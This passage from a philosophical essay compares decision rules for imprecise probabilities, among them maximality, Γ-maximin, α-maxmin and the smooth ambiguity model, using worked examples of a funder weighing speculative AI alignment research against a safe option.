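Mogensen's conclusion about bed nets also applies to research on long-run risks, and he mentions efforts to reduce the danger of extinction from artificial intelligence. The effects of these efforts unfold over periods too long to observe, so people have to rely on intuitive guesses, which have a poor record where evidence can test them. Mogensen therefore doubts that maximality will require anyone to support these efforts. In the standard example, too, the funder may support the agenda but does not have to.

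However, the range has a different source in the two cases. The funder in the standard example doubts whether the agenda will succeed but knows that success would be good and failure would do no harm, whereas Mogensen's donor doubts whether the overall effect of saving lives is good or bad. Uncertainty about the direction of an effect can overturn conclusions that hold across the whole range of odds. If success were worth 20,000 units, the agenda would be worth between 20 and 2,000 units, which is always more than the safe option. But if the agenda also had side effects, such as helping companies to build more powerful systems sooner, and their expected value might be anywhere from −30 to 30 units, its lowest value would be −10 units. Maximality would then permit the funder to choose the safe option.

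The safe option could also have unknown side effects. If a funder counts all such effects, maximality permits almost everything. To leave them out, the funder needs a reason other than that they are small, since Mogensen argues that nobody knows how large they are. Ignoring them is especially hard to justify for someone who funds alignment research because of its effect on the long-run future.

One commenter on the summary worried that maximality would also permit too much in ordinary life. There are reasons for and against having children, and social science rarely shows that one public policy is best, so under maximality either choice about children would be rational, and so would many different policies. This may be the right answer about having children, but it is more troubling for a government or a foundation, which has to justify its spending to other people.

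### When the safe option improves

Suppose the safe option is worth 15 units instead of 10. The break-even probability rises from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, which is still inside the range, so maximality and E-admissibility still permit both options. The same holds for every value of the safe option between 1 and 100 units.

Philosophers often use small improvements of this kind to distinguish indifference from incomparability. If the funder were indifferent between the agenda and the safe option, adding 5 units to the safe option would make it the better choice. It doesn't, so the two options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal.

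A funder with a single probability can also be unmoved by such a change. The arithmetic midpoint of the range, 5.05 percent, and the log-uniform mean, about 2.15 percent, both favour the agenda whether the safe option is worth 10 units or 15. The difference appears with larger improvements:

| Value of safe option | Using 5.05 percent | Using 2.15 percent | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | Fund | Fund | Either |
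| 15 units | Fund | Fund | Either |
| 30 units | Fund | Reject | Either |
| 99 units | Reject | Reject | Either |
| 101 units | Reject | Reject | Reject |

When the safe option is worth 99 units, the agenda is better only if its chance of success is between 9.9 and 10 percent, but maximality still permits the funder to choose it. If the safe option were worth 101 units, maximality would forbid choosing the agenda.

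Defenders of the rule can reply that nothing in the credal set would justify a different answer. By assumption, the evidence favours no part of the range over another. To call the agenda a poor choice because only a small part of the range supports it, the funder would have to decide how much weight that part deserves, which a funder with a range has declined to do. Even the size of that part depends on the scale used, since the stretch from 9 to 10 percent is about a tenth of the range in percentage points but about a fortieth on a logarithmic scale.

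This reply works if the range is all the funder knows, but most funders know more. The 10 percent figure may have come from one enthusiastic reviewer while four others gave figures near 1 percent, and a range that treats every figure within it alike leaves this out. So the permissive verdict accurately reflects the credal set, but the set may represent the evidence poorly. Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, responds by treating the justification for an option as a matter of degree.

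Vinding's essay was entered in a competition held in August for the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). So was a short note against the maximality rule by a writer using the name JohannWolfgang, who imagines someone who thinks the chance that a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of human extinction is between 45 and 65 percent. Supporting a pause is the better choice at 65 percent and the worse one at 45 percent, so the rule allows the person to support it, oppose it or do nothing. JohannWolfgang objects that the rule uses only the two ends of the range and so ignores that the evidence leans towards a pause, which the range was partly meant to record. The writer compares looking for an unfavourable but possible probability to motivated reasoning, and adds that the person gets no more guidance than someone who thinks the odds are exactly even.

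The complaint about the ends is correct for a choice that depends on one uncertain event. Expected value then changes at a constant rate with the probability, so an option that is better than another at both ends of the range is also better everywhere between them. The comparison with even odds understates the problem. Any small extra advantage of opposing the pause, such as a saving in effort, would sway a person with exactly even odds, but the person with the range of 45 to 65 percent could still choose either side.

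The objection is weaker against E-admissibility when there are several options, because one of them might be best only in the middle of the range. Troffaes gives an example with a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28 and 70 percent. One of his six bets, which pays 3 units on heads and 2 on tails, is the best when the chance of heads is between two fifths and two thirds, but not at either end of the range.

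### Thornley's coin

The essay that won the competition uses options like the half-sized grant to argue that a range gives more guidance than it seems to. It argues against DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026), which concludes that we are never justified in preferring one action to another based on its consequences for everyone. DiGiovanni's normative premise is that to prefer A to B, we must be able to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value. He holds that our understanding of the consequences is too coarse for this.

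Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, describes a person who knows so little about a claim X that their probabilities for it run from below 1 percent to above 99 percent. The person can save 100 lives if X is true, save 100 lives if X is false, or save one life for certain. Each bet is worth less than one life at one end of the range, so neither is better than the certain life at every probability, and maximality permits saving the one life. But at every probability one of the bets saves at least 50 lives in expectation, so saving one is never the best choice. Thornley thinks saving the one life would plainly be wrong, and that the premise must be false if it implies otherwise.

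He then gives the person a fair coin. Betting on X if it lands heads and against X if it lands tails saves 50 lives in expectation whatever the probability of X, because the two bets average out. This lottery is better than the certain life throughout the range, so even someone who accepts DiGiovanni's premise should prefer it. The rest of the argument generalises from this case:

- If an option is never best at any probability in the credal set, some lottery over the other options is better than it at every probability. This is a known mathematical result, which holds when the list of options is finite and the credal set has no gaps and includes its boundaries.
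- If an option is the only best one at some probability, no other option or lottery can be better than it at every probability.
- It is therefore wrong to choose an option that is never best, and permissible to choose one that is the only best option somewhere.

Tossing a coin between the agenda and the safe option is worth 500p + 5 units, which is 1 unit more than the half-sized grant at every chance of success. So if the funder may use a lottery, maximality forbids the half-sized grant as well, and the main disagreement between the two rules disappears. Troffaes made the same point about a bet that pays 2.35 units whichever way his coin lands. Maximality permits this bet, although a suitable lottery over two other bets is worth 2.4 units either way.

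Thornley's argument does not settle the original choice between the agenda and the safe option, because each is the only best option in part of the range. It can settle more when the funder has rival agendas to choose from. Suppose two research programmes rest on opposite hypotheses about how advanced systems learn. Each has a 4 percent chance of producing 1,000 units if its hypothesis is true and no chance otherwise, and the funder's credence in either hypothesis runs from 10 to 90 percent. Each programme is then worth between 4 and 36 units, and at every credence at least one is worth 20 or more, so the safe option, worth 10 units, is never the best choice. E-admissibility therefore requires the funder to support one of the speculative programmes, but permits either one. Maximality without lotteries would still permit the safe option.

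### Doubts about the coin

Jesse Clifton, one of the competition's judges, raised three doubts in the comments. One is that being best at some probability is weak support for choosing an option. An option might be ideal at one probability and terrible at another, while another option that ordinary morality strongly favours is never quite the best. Clifton thinks choosing the latter should at least be permissible. Thornley agreed that it could be permissible overall, once a person accounts for their uncertainty about which moral view is right.

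Clifton also doubts that people can tell which options are never best, because there are so many possible courses of action. Thornley had proposed a test that compares an option with those on either side of it. He argued that donating exactly $5 to Make-A-Wish is never best, because no amount of reflection could show that it does more good than both $4.99 and $5.01. A commenter pointed out that the three donations might be equally good, in which case $5 would be tied for best. Thornley conceded that the test fails. A person instead has to ask whether reflection could lead them to judge an option at least as good as every other available option, which he admits is much harder to answer.

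A funder who prefers the coin toss to the half-sized grant knows that the preference won't last. The toss will leave the funder with either the agenda (heads) or the safe option (tails), and neither is better than the half-sized grant at every probability. Clifton finds it hard to believe that anyone must prefer a lottery when they don't prefer any of its possible results. He admits that he has no fix without drawbacks of its own.

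Thornley accepts that this is odd, and points out that the principles can have an even odder consequence, requiring a person to prefer a lottery that will very probably leave them worse off. For example, someone with a certain 10 units could be offered a lottery with a 90 percent chance of 9 units and a 5 percent chance of each of two opposite bets. If each bet pays 100 units when it wins, the lottery's expected value is 13.1 units at every probability in the set. He replies that rejecting such results means rejecting one of the principles behind them, such as the principle that an option is better if it has a higher expected value at every probability in the set.

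Another commenter objected that a lottery can rule out an option only if the person can choose the lottery. Thornley answered with an example in which you remember once finding an option better than B but have forgotten what it was. He thinks it would still be wrong to choose B. The example is persuasive if the forgotten option could be found again, but less persuasive for a foundation whose rules forbid allocating money by lot. Still, the foundation can see what is wrong with the half-sized grant without a lottery. An equal split without the overhead would have the same expected value as the coin toss, so the grant's fault is the unit wasted on overhead.

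### Choosing among permitted options

When the rules permit both the agenda and the safe option, the funder still has to choose where to send the money. Thornley advises checking whether any moral constraint rules out an option, then choosing freely among the rest. In practice, he would choose the option with the highest expected value, calculated with the probability he would give if forced to name one.

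This resembles using a single probability, and Thornley describes his conclusion as almost back where the argument began, though he later agreed with a commenter that this may have been an overstatement. Unlike a precise Bayesian, a funder with a range may use different probabilities for different decisions, but can claim only to have avoided the forbidden options, not to have chosen the best one.

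A foundation that can use a different probability for each decision can end up with a sure loss. Suppose it has set money aside for a safe programme worth 15 units. In spring it moves the money to the agenda, which maximality permits because the agenda's chance of success might be above 1.5 percent. In autumn, having learned nothing new, it moves the money to another safe programme worth 10 units, which maximality permits because the agenda's chance might be below 1 percent. Together, these two permitted moves lose the foundation 5 units at every probability in the range. Elga's two bets raise the same problem, and the remedy is similar. The foundation has to judge its decisions together, for example by refusing any exchange that would leave it with less than it could have kept. Using one probability for all its decisions would also prevent the loss.

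A funder can also decide on grounds that the expected values leave out. A foundation may have staff who can supervise one kind of project well, or it may have made a promise to an existing grantee. Mogensen notes that even philosophers who think donors must choose effective charities allow exceptions for strong enough personal reasons. If it is indeterminate which charity is more effective, weaker reasons may be enough. But if better supervision raises the chance of success, that effect belongs in the range of odds, and the funder should not count it again as a separate reason. A general preference for the option with better-known odds amounts to adopting a different decision rule.

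However the funder chooses, it can truthfully tell rejected applicants that the evidence allowed either choice and that it made one, but not that the evidence showed their proposal to be worse. Some funders may find this uncomfortable enough to look for other options, such as starting with a small grant and deciding again once the range has narrowed.

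## Γ-maximin: judging a research agenda by its worst plausible odds

Under Γ-maximin, the funder scores each option by its lowest expected value across the probabilities in the credal set, then chooses the option with the highest score. In the standard example, the agenda scores 1 unit, its expected value at a 0.1 percent chance of success. The safe option scores 10 units, so the funder chooses it.

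Maximality and E-admissibility would permit either option. But Γ-maximin ranks every option, so it leaves the choice open only when two tie for first place.

The rules also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose the funder learns that the agenda's chance of success is at least 2 percent. Maximality had permitted both options but now rules out the safe one. As Troffaes notes, the list of acceptable options under maximality or E-admissibility gets shorter as the credal set shrinks, but this is not true of Γ-maximin. Under that rule, the agenda's score rises from 1 unit to 20, so the funder must now choose the option it previously had to reject.

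### Worst odds and worst outcomes

Γ-maximin is easy to confuse with plain maximin, a rule associated with the statistician Abraham Wald. Plain maximin ignores probabilities and compares the worst outcome of each option. The agenda's worst outcome is failure, worth nothing, so a funder using plain maximin would choose the safe option even if the agenda were known to have a 99 percent chance of success. Under Γ-maximin, the same agenda would score 990 units and beat the safe option.

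Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, illustrates plain maximin with an investor who knows what several stocks would pay in three economic scenarios but not how likely the scenarios are. The last column adds to his example the assumption that each scenario has at least a 20 percent chance.

| Stock | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Worst payoff | Lowest expected value |
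|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 37 | 25 | 23 | 23 | 26.2 |
| Second | 49 | 70 | 2 | 2 | 25.0 |
| Third | 4 | 96 | 1 | 1 | 20.6 |
| Fourth | 22 | 76 | 25 | 22 | 33.4 |

Plain maximin selects the first stock because its worst payoff is 1 unit higher than the fourth's, although the fourth pays 51 units more in the second scenario. Γ-maximin selects the fourth, and would do so even if the investor knew only that each scenario had at least a 2.5 percent chance.

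Γ-maximin and maximin coincide for someone who knows nothing about the probabilities. For each outcome, the credal set then includes a distribution that makes it certain, so an option's lowest expected value is the value of its worst outcome. Troffaes describes Γ-maximin as the best strategy in a game against an opponent who picks the least favourable probabilities in the set. The opponent can't choose the outcome itself, so at the bottom of the funder's range, the agenda still succeeds one time in a thousand.

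### Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem

The best-known foundation for Γ-maximin is a theorem by the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper published in a journal in 1989. They prove that a person's preferences fit Γ-maximin exactly when they satisfy a short list of conditions, or axioms. The preferences are between acts, whose results may depend on facts the person does not know. A constant act, such as the safe option, has the same result whatever the facts are. A mixture of two acts is a lottery that determines which one the person gets.

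Most of the axioms are also part of expected utility theory. The person can rank any two acts, and the rankings are consistent. If one act does at least as well as another whatever the facts are, the person ranks it at least as high. The important change is to the independence axiom, which in its standard form requires a person who prefers one act to another to keep that preference when a lottery mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with any third act. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act is constant, and call the weaker condition certainty-independence.

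Ellsberg's urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls shows why they weaken it. A bet that pays $100 if the ball is red has a lowest expected value of $0, so someone following Γ-maximin would rather have $30 for certain. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the person gets the option they chose or a $100 bet on black:

- Someone who chose the bet on red has an equal chance of a bet on red and a bet on black, which is worth $50 whatever the mix of colours.
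- Someone who chose the $30 has a prospect worth between $15 and $65, so its lowest expected value is $15.

The person now prefers to start with the bet on red. The standard axiom forbids this reversal, but certainty-independence allows it because a bet on black is not a constant act. If the coin offered a certain $20 instead of the bet on black, the lowest expected value would be $10 when starting with the bet on red and $25 when starting with the $30, so the person would still prefer the $30. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the standard axiom ignores hedging, the use of one uncertain bet to offset another. They add that people can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily, and so are less likely to reverse their preferences.

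Under their other distinctive axiom, uncertainty aversion, a person who is indifferent between two acts must like any mixture of them at least as much as either one. *Decision-making under risk* (2023) describes the underlying idea as a benefit from "smoothing" payoffs over the possible states of the world. The two research programmes that rest on opposite hypotheses, discussed earlier, are an example. Each is worth between 4 and 36 units, but a fair coin toss between them is worth 20 units at every credence, so the toss raises the score from 4 to 20. A precise Bayesian who is indifferent between the programmes gains nothing from the toss but still satisfies the axiom, which does not require the mixture to be better.

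The theorem does not show that the axioms are requirements of rationality. It also derives the set of probabilities from the person's preferences, not from the evidence. A funder whose evidence supports odds of 0.1 to 10 percent would still satisfy all the axioms if they scored every agenda by its lowest expected value over odds of 1 to 5 percent. Applying the rule to the whole range the evidence supports therefore needs a separate argument. Gilboa and Schmeidler also discuss a second interpretation, closer to the funder's situation, in which the set contains the possible probability distributions in a statistical problem.

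### Why a funder might judge by the minimum

A funder who follows Γ-maximin can guarantee a minimum expected value. If the true chance of success is anywhere in the range, the chosen option's expected value is at least as high as its score, and no other available option has a higher guaranteed minimum. The actual result can still fall below that minimum. If success were worth 20,000 units and the lowest chance in the range were 0.1 percent, the agenda would score 20 units, but at that chance it would fail 999 times in 1,000.

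A minimum expected value is especially useful to people who spend other people's money. Suppose a foundation's donors disagree about the agenda, but all put its chance of success somewhere between 0.1 and 10 percent. If the foundation chooses the safe option, every donor can agree that the gift had an expected value of at least 10 units. If it funds the agenda, the most sceptical donor can say that the expected value was 1 unit.

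Applicants would also find it hard to win a grant by exaggerating. Persuading an enthusiastic reviewer to raise the top of the range from 10 to 30 percent would not change the agenda's score. They would have to persuade the reviewer who gave the lowest estimate. But one hostile reviewer could block a proposal with a credible estimate of 0.01 percent, even if everyone else estimates 5 percent.

The argument from donors can also be challenged, because a donor who thinks the chance of success is 10 percent can complain that the safe option gave up 90 units of expected value. The foundation can give the sceptic's complaint more weight only if it thinks falling below a minimum is worse than missing an opportunity. That is reasonable if it promised donors dependable results, but not if they gave money for long shots.

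A funder using Γ-maximin also doesn't have to invent a number inside the range, or choose between the arithmetic midpoint and the log-uniform mean. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that a person who names 0.8 only because they had to name something may have no reason for choosing 0.8. He accuses orthodox Bayesians of "advocating false precision". The same encyclopedia entry attributes to the philosopher Jon Williamson the complaint that people with credal sets cannot compare their options and so become paralysed. That complaint doesn't apply to Γ-maximin, because the funder can compare any two scores.

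### Large stakes can require funding

When the alternative has a known value, Γ-maximin gives the same verdict as expected value with a credence equal to the lower end of the range. The funder should choose the agenda if

lower end of the range × value of success > value of the safe option.

In the standard example, success would have to be worth more than 10,000 units. This table gives the threshold for other ranges, with the safe option still worth 10 units.

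| Lower end of the range | Γ-maximin requires funding if success is worth more than |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1,000 units |
| 0.1 percent | 10,000 units |
| 0.001 percent | 1,000,000 units |
| One in a billion | 10 billion units |

Γ-maximin can still favor proposals that promise a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, even though someone might adopt it to resist them. Whenever the lower end of the range of odds is above zero, a large enough benefit will outweigh the low odds.

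Discussions of extinction do involve prizes that large. By Bostrom's estimate, mentioned earlier, lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth at least 100 trillion lives, if value increases in proportion. If an agenda would achieve this by succeeding, and its chance of success is at least one in a billion, it would score at least 100,000 lives. A funder who accepted these figures would have to choose it over a charity certain to save 10 people, or even 10,000.

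Γ-maximin sets a higher threshold for funding when failure does harm. If a failed agenda did 5 units of harm, for example by drawing researchers away from better work, the threshold in the standard example would rise from 10,000 to about 15,000 units. These calculations also assume that the danger the world faces without the agenda is known, and ambiguity about that danger can change the verdict.

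### When the alternative is also uncertain

A funder's alternative is often another alignment agenda rather than the safe option. Suppose a conventional agenda builds on methods that already have some record and would produce the same 1,000 units if it succeeded. Its chance of success is between 0.5 and 2 percent, so its expected value is between 5 and 20 units. Γ-maximin selects the conventional agenda because its lowest expected value is 5 units, compared with 1 for the speculative agenda. However, the speculative agenda's highest expected value is 100 units, compared with 20 for the conventional one.

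Someone who settled on one probability for each agenda would not make this choice under any of the averages discussed earlier:

| Method | Speculative agenda | Conventional agenda | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic midpoint | 50.5 units | 12.5 units | Speculative |
| Mean of log-uniform spread | 21.5 units | 10.8 units | Speculative |
| Geometric midpoint | 10 units | 10 units | Indifferent |
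| Γ-maximin | 1 unit | 5 units | Conventional |

Both ranges have a geometric midpoint of 1 percent. The speculative agenda's range extends a factor of ten in each direction, from 0.1 to 10 percent, while the conventional agenda's extends a factor of two, from 0.5 to 2 percent. Γ-maximin penalises the speculative agenda's wider range because its minimum is lower.

However, a wide range is not a disadvantage in itself. If the conventional agenda were known to have exactly a 0.09 percent chance of success, it would score 0.9 units, and Γ-maximin would select the speculative agenda despite its much wider range.

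If many funders followed Γ-maximin, conventional agendas would tend to receive the money. This could last for a long time, because a new idea often needs early research to justify a higher estimate of its odds. A funder using the rule may even refuse useful information.

### What the minimum leaves out

Γ-maximin compares agendas only by their worst-case scores, so a small advantage there can outweigh a much larger possible gain. If the conventional agenda's chance of success were exactly 0.11 percent instead of 0.09 percent, it would score 1.1 units. The funder would then have to choose it over the speculative agenda, which scores 1 unit in the worst case but might be worth 100.

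Γ-maximin also does not account for how the chances of two agendas are connected. Suppose the speculative agenda and the original conventional agenda depend on the same assumption about how AI systems learn, so that their chances rise together linearly from the bottom of each range to the top. The speculative agenda then has the higher expected value whenever its chance of success is above about 0.57 percent. But this connection does not change either agenda's Γ-maximin score, so the funder must still choose the conventional agenda.

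The rule can select an option that is never the best. In Troffaes's coin example, it selects the bet that pays 2.35 units either way, unless the lottery worth 2.4 units is also available.

Defenders of Γ-maximin can reply, like defenders of maximality, that counting the upper part of the range would mean inventing weights for it. But scoring each option by its highest expected value would avoid weights too, so lack of evidence is not enough to justify using only the lowest. The funder also needs a reason for caution, such as a promise to donors. Troffaes accordingly recommends Γ-maximin only for people interested solely in the most pessimistic solution.

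Whether this kind of caution is rational remains disputed. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, accepts Al-Najjar and Weinstein's criticism and argues that a person should aim for robustness rather than try to avoid ambiguity. On his account, a robust choice depends on which options are available and may violate the usual consistency conditions. If the person has to satisfy those conditions, ambiguity aversion is a "semi-rational" response. This challenges Gilboa and Schmeidler's assumption that a person has one consistent ranking of all acts.

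### Dependence on the lowest estimate

Γ-maximin doesn't require the funder to pick a number inside the range, but it makes the decision depend on the lower end. Suppose success is worth 20,000 units and the safe option is worth 10. If the lower end is 0.1 percent, the agenda scores 20 units and the funder must choose it. At 0.05 percent, the two options tie. At 0.04 percent, the agenda scores 8 and the funder must reject it. Raising the upper end from 10 to 50 percent would not change any of these results.

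The lower end of the range is also likely to have the least evidence behind it. If agendas of a certain kind have a 0.1 percent chance of success, it takes 1,000 of them on average to produce the first success. Nobody has a record of 1,000 comparable alignment agendas, so a reviewer can hardly tell 0.1 percent from 0.04 percent.

This objection is weaker when the lower end is far from the break-even probability. In the standard example, the lower end would have to rise tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent, before the agenda tied with the safe option. A funder can be very unsure about the exact figure and still be confident that it is below 1 percent. The verdict is uncertain only when the possible values for the lower end fall on both sides of the break-even probability, as they do when success is worth 20,000 units.

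Another reply is to give poorly supported probabilities less influence. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes a generalisation of Γ-maximin called variational preferences, which attaches a penalty to each probability distribution. An option's score is the lowest total, across all distributions, of its expected value plus the penalty, so a distribution with a large penalty is less likely to determine the score. Γ-maximin is the special case in which the penalty is zero for every distribution in the credal set and infinite for every other.

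In the standard example, suppose all but one of the reviewers put the chance of success between 2 and 10 percent, and the funder adds a penalty of 15 units at every probability below 2 percent. The agenda's lowest total is 20 units between 2 and 10 percent and 1 + 15 = 16 units below 2 percent, so its score is 16. The funder should choose it over the safe option, which still scores 10. With a penalty of only 5 units, the agenda would score 6 and the funder should reject it.

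Other proposals also record that some probabilities are better supported than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Gärdenfors and Sahlin that adds an index of reliability to the set of probabilities. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) gives each probability a weight, but it combines the weights with regret instead of the lowest expected value.

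These methods address the objection about a single outlying estimate, but they require numbers that Γ-maximin was meant to avoid needing. In the example, the verdict depends on whether the penalty is above or below 9 units, and it's hard to see what evidence could determine that. The funder could at least set the penalty before seeing any applications and use it for all of them.

### Choosing on someone else's behalf

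Accountability to donors also raises the question of whether people who accept Γ-maximin should want others to use it for them. In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) tests a decision theory by asking which theory it would tell a person to adopt. He calls a theory self-undermining if it does not permit its own adoption. He argues that such a theory cannot be correct, because it could never be irrational for an ideal agent to use the correct theory of rationality.

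Pettigrew prefers this test to arguments like Elga's, which rely on pairs of bets. He thinks such cases prove little, because a rule that does badly in one situation may make up for it in others. He uses the rule under examination to weigh the situations against each other fairly.

He applies the test to Γ-maximin and five other rules for credal sets, and concludes that nearly all rules of this kind are self-undermining. A standard version of expected utility theory passes. According to the lecture handout *choosing from a point of view*, if a theory fails in the worst way, a person who uses it would not be happy to let anyone else who uses it choose for them. If Γ-maximin failed in this way, donors who accepted it would have a reason not to let a foundation apply it to their money.

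The result may depend on which decisions people expect to face. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek find in *Choosing How to Choose* that theories that accommodate attitudes to risk undermine themselves under some kinds of uncertainty about future decisions. If the same is true of Γ-maximin, a foundation that considers only a few kinds of grant would have to run the test on those grants to know whether the objection applies to it.

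## Rules between the best and the worst case

Unlike Γ-maximin, some rules let a funder be cautious and still take the upper part of the range into account. Each requires an additional input, such as a weight for the best case, and the funding decision can depend on that input.

### Weighting the highest and lowest expected values

The simplest compromise is to average each option's highest and lowest expected values. The optimism weight, w, is the share that goes to the highest:

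score = w × highest expected value + (1 − w) × lowest expected value.

In the standard example, the agenda scores 100w + (1 − w) = 1 + 99w, while the safe option scores 10 for any w. The funder should choose the agenda if w is above 9/99 = 1/11, or about 9 percent.

Economists call this rule α-maxmin or α-MEU, but sources define α in opposite ways. Buchak uses α as the weight on the highest expected value, while *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2002) uses it as the weight on the lowest. If α is 0.95, the agenda scores 95.05 on Buchak's definition and 5.95 on the other, so a funder who takes the number from one source and the formula from the other will get the wrong score.

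| Optimism weight | Agenda's score | Equivalent known chance of success | Fund if success is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Γ-maximin) | 1 | 0.1 percent | 10,000 units |
| 5 percent | 5.95 | 0.6 percent | 1,681 units |
| 1/11 | 10 | 1 percent | 1,000 units |
| 25 percent | 25.75 | 2.6 percent | 388 units |
| 50 percent | 50.5 | 5.05 percent | 198 units |

Buchak counts any optimism weight below 50 percent as ambiguity aversion, so a funder can dislike unknown odds quite strongly and still have to fund the agenda.

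The rule uses different probabilities for different bets, although the third column makes it look as if it settles on one. Someone with an optimism weight of 25 percent values a $100 bet on red from Ellsberg's unknown urn at $25, and the same bet on black at $25 too. Both are worth less to them than a $100 bet on the urn with 50 balls of each colour, so they make the choices that Ellsberg observed.

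Giving weight to the best case also removes Γ-maximin's protection against inflated high estimates. If the optimism weight is 5 percent and an enthusiastic reviewer persuades the funder to raise the top of the range from 10 to 30 percent, the agenda's score rises from 5.95 to 15.95 and the verdict changes. The funder therefore has to examine the highest estimate as carefully as the lowest.

### Where the rule comes from

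The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the idea in 1951 for people who know nothing about the probabilities. He applied the weights to an option's best and worst outcomes instead of its highest and lowest expected values. The agenda's outcomes are 1,000 and 0, so under Hurwicz's version the funder should choose it if the optimism weight is above 1 percent.

Hurwicz later refined his account of such choices with Kenneth Arrow in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (online edition 2011). *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains that a rule based only on the best and worst cases need not give them fixed weights. The weights could depend on the gap between the two values, for example, so that a funder becomes more cautious as the gap widens.

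Ghirardato and colleagues give conditions under which the weights on the best and worst case must be fixed. They call a person's preference between two options unambiguous if it survives when the person mixes both options, in the same proportion, with any third option. They show that a preference is unambiguous exactly when the preferred option has at least as high an expected value under every probability in some set. They then add an axiom that two options are equally good if they have the same highest and lowest expected values across that set. Together with their other axioms, this makes the score a weighted average of those two values, with a constant weight α.

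However, Eichberger, Grant and colleagues (2011), in *The [alpha]-MEU model*, prove that when there are finitely many possible states of the world, preferences of this kind satisfy the axioms only if α is 0 or 1, so the person must consider only the worst case or only the best. They also show by example that intermediate weights can satisfy the axioms when the states form a continuum.

In the standard example, where the agenda either succeeds or fails, one cannot tell from a funder's choices whether the funder has a wide range and some optimism, or a narrower range and none. A funder with an optimism weight of 20 percent values the agenda as though its chance of success were 2.08 percent, and a bet against the agenda as though that chance were 8.02 percent. Someone who followed Γ-maximin with a range of 2.08 to 8.02 percent would value every such bet exactly as this funder does. Hartmann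 (2021) calls this well-known feature of the model "multiplicity of representation".

A funder whose range comes from evidence doesn't have to infer it from choices, and so can still give some weight to both the best and the worst case. But if the problem has two outcomes, the funder can't cite Ghirardato and colleagues' axioms to support that weighting.

The axiom about equal ranges is also open to doubt. Suppose ten reviewers assess two agendas, each worth 1,000 units if it succeeds. For the first, nine reviewers estimate a 10 percent chance of success and one estimates 0.1 percent. For the second, one reviewer estimates 10 percent and nine estimate 0.1 percent. Both agendas have expected values between 1 and 100 units, so they tie under every optimism weight, though almost anyone would prefer the first. Gaspars-Wieloch warns that Hurwicz's criterion can give "quite illogical" results,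 and proposes combining it with Laplace's approach, which treats every scenario as equally likely.

### The smooth ambiguity model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, use all the probabilities a person considers relevant, not only those that give the highest and lowest expected values. The funder calculates the agenda's expected value at each probability, transforms each result with an increasing function φ (the Greek letter phi), and averages the transformed values:

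score = sum of (weight of each probability × φ of the expected value at that probability).

The weights are second-order probabilities, or how likely the funder thinks each possible chance of success is to be correct. The function φ represents the funder's attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to maximising expected value with the average probability. If φ is concave (rising less and less steeply), the funder is averse to ambiguity, and a gain at the optimistic end counts for less than an equal gain at the pessimistic end.

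Suppose the funder gives half the weight to a 0.1 percent chance and half to a 10 percent chance, so that the agenda's expected value is either 1 or 100 units. With a natural logarithm as φ, the score is

½ ln(1) + ½ ln(100) = ln(10).

The agenda is then exactly as good as a guaranteed 10 units, so the funder is indifferent. With a square root, the score is ½ × 1 + ½ × 10 = 5.5. Since 5.5² = 30.25, the agenda is as good as a guaranteed 30.25 units, and the funder should choose it.

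The weights can matter as much as the function. This table shows the certain amount that the funder would value as much as the agenda under different weights.

| Weights | Straight line | Square root | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half on each end of the range | 50.5 | 30.25 | 10 |
| Even across percentage points | 50.5 | 45.3 | 38.5 |
| Even across multiples (log-uniform) | 21.5 | 15.3 | 10 |

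None of these combinations makes the safe option better, though two of them tie. The funder would need a more cautious function or more weight on the low odds to reject the agenda. For example, with a square-root function and weight only on the two ends of the range, the funder should reject the agenda if the 10 percent chance gets less than about 24 percent of the weight.

In a 2002 working paper, also titled *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji single out another function, φ(x) = −(1/a) × e^(−ax), in which a larger a means more aversion to ambiguity. With half the weight on each end of the range, the funder should choose the agenda if a is below about 0.077. Under this function, the choice can also depend on the scale of the amounts. If a is 0.05, the agenda is equivalent to a guaranteed 14.7 units, which is more than the safe option's 10.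 But if every amount were five times as large, so that the safe option was worth 50 units and success 5,000, the agenda would be equivalent to only 18.9 guaranteed units and the funder should reject it. With the logarithm or the square root, the funder's choice is the same at both scales.

The model's main attraction is that it separates what a person knows from how cautious they are. Under Γ-maximin, a wider set of probabilities could mean poorer evidence or greater caution. If the set represents only the evidence, everyone who follows the rule has the same extreme aversion to ambiguity. Klibanoff and colleagues treat Γ-maximin as the limiting case of their model with infinite ambiguity aversion.

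Klibanoff and colleagues' motivating example is close to a funder's situation. A manager asks several experts how likely a venture is to succeed, gets different numbers, and has some opinion about each expert's credibility. The manager might put a 20 percent chance on one expert being the best informed, but trust that figure much less than a 20 percent chance in a lottery. Klibanoff and colleagues think it makes sense to be more cautious about the less trusted figure.

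Many funders have some idea which of their reviewers are more credible, but credal sets were meant to make second-order weights unnecessary. A funder who cannot justify a chance of success of 5.05 percent will find it hard to justify a 50 percent chance that the right figure is 10 percent. Once the funder has weights, a precise Bayesian will ask why the funder doesn't maximise expected value, so applying φ needs a separate reason.

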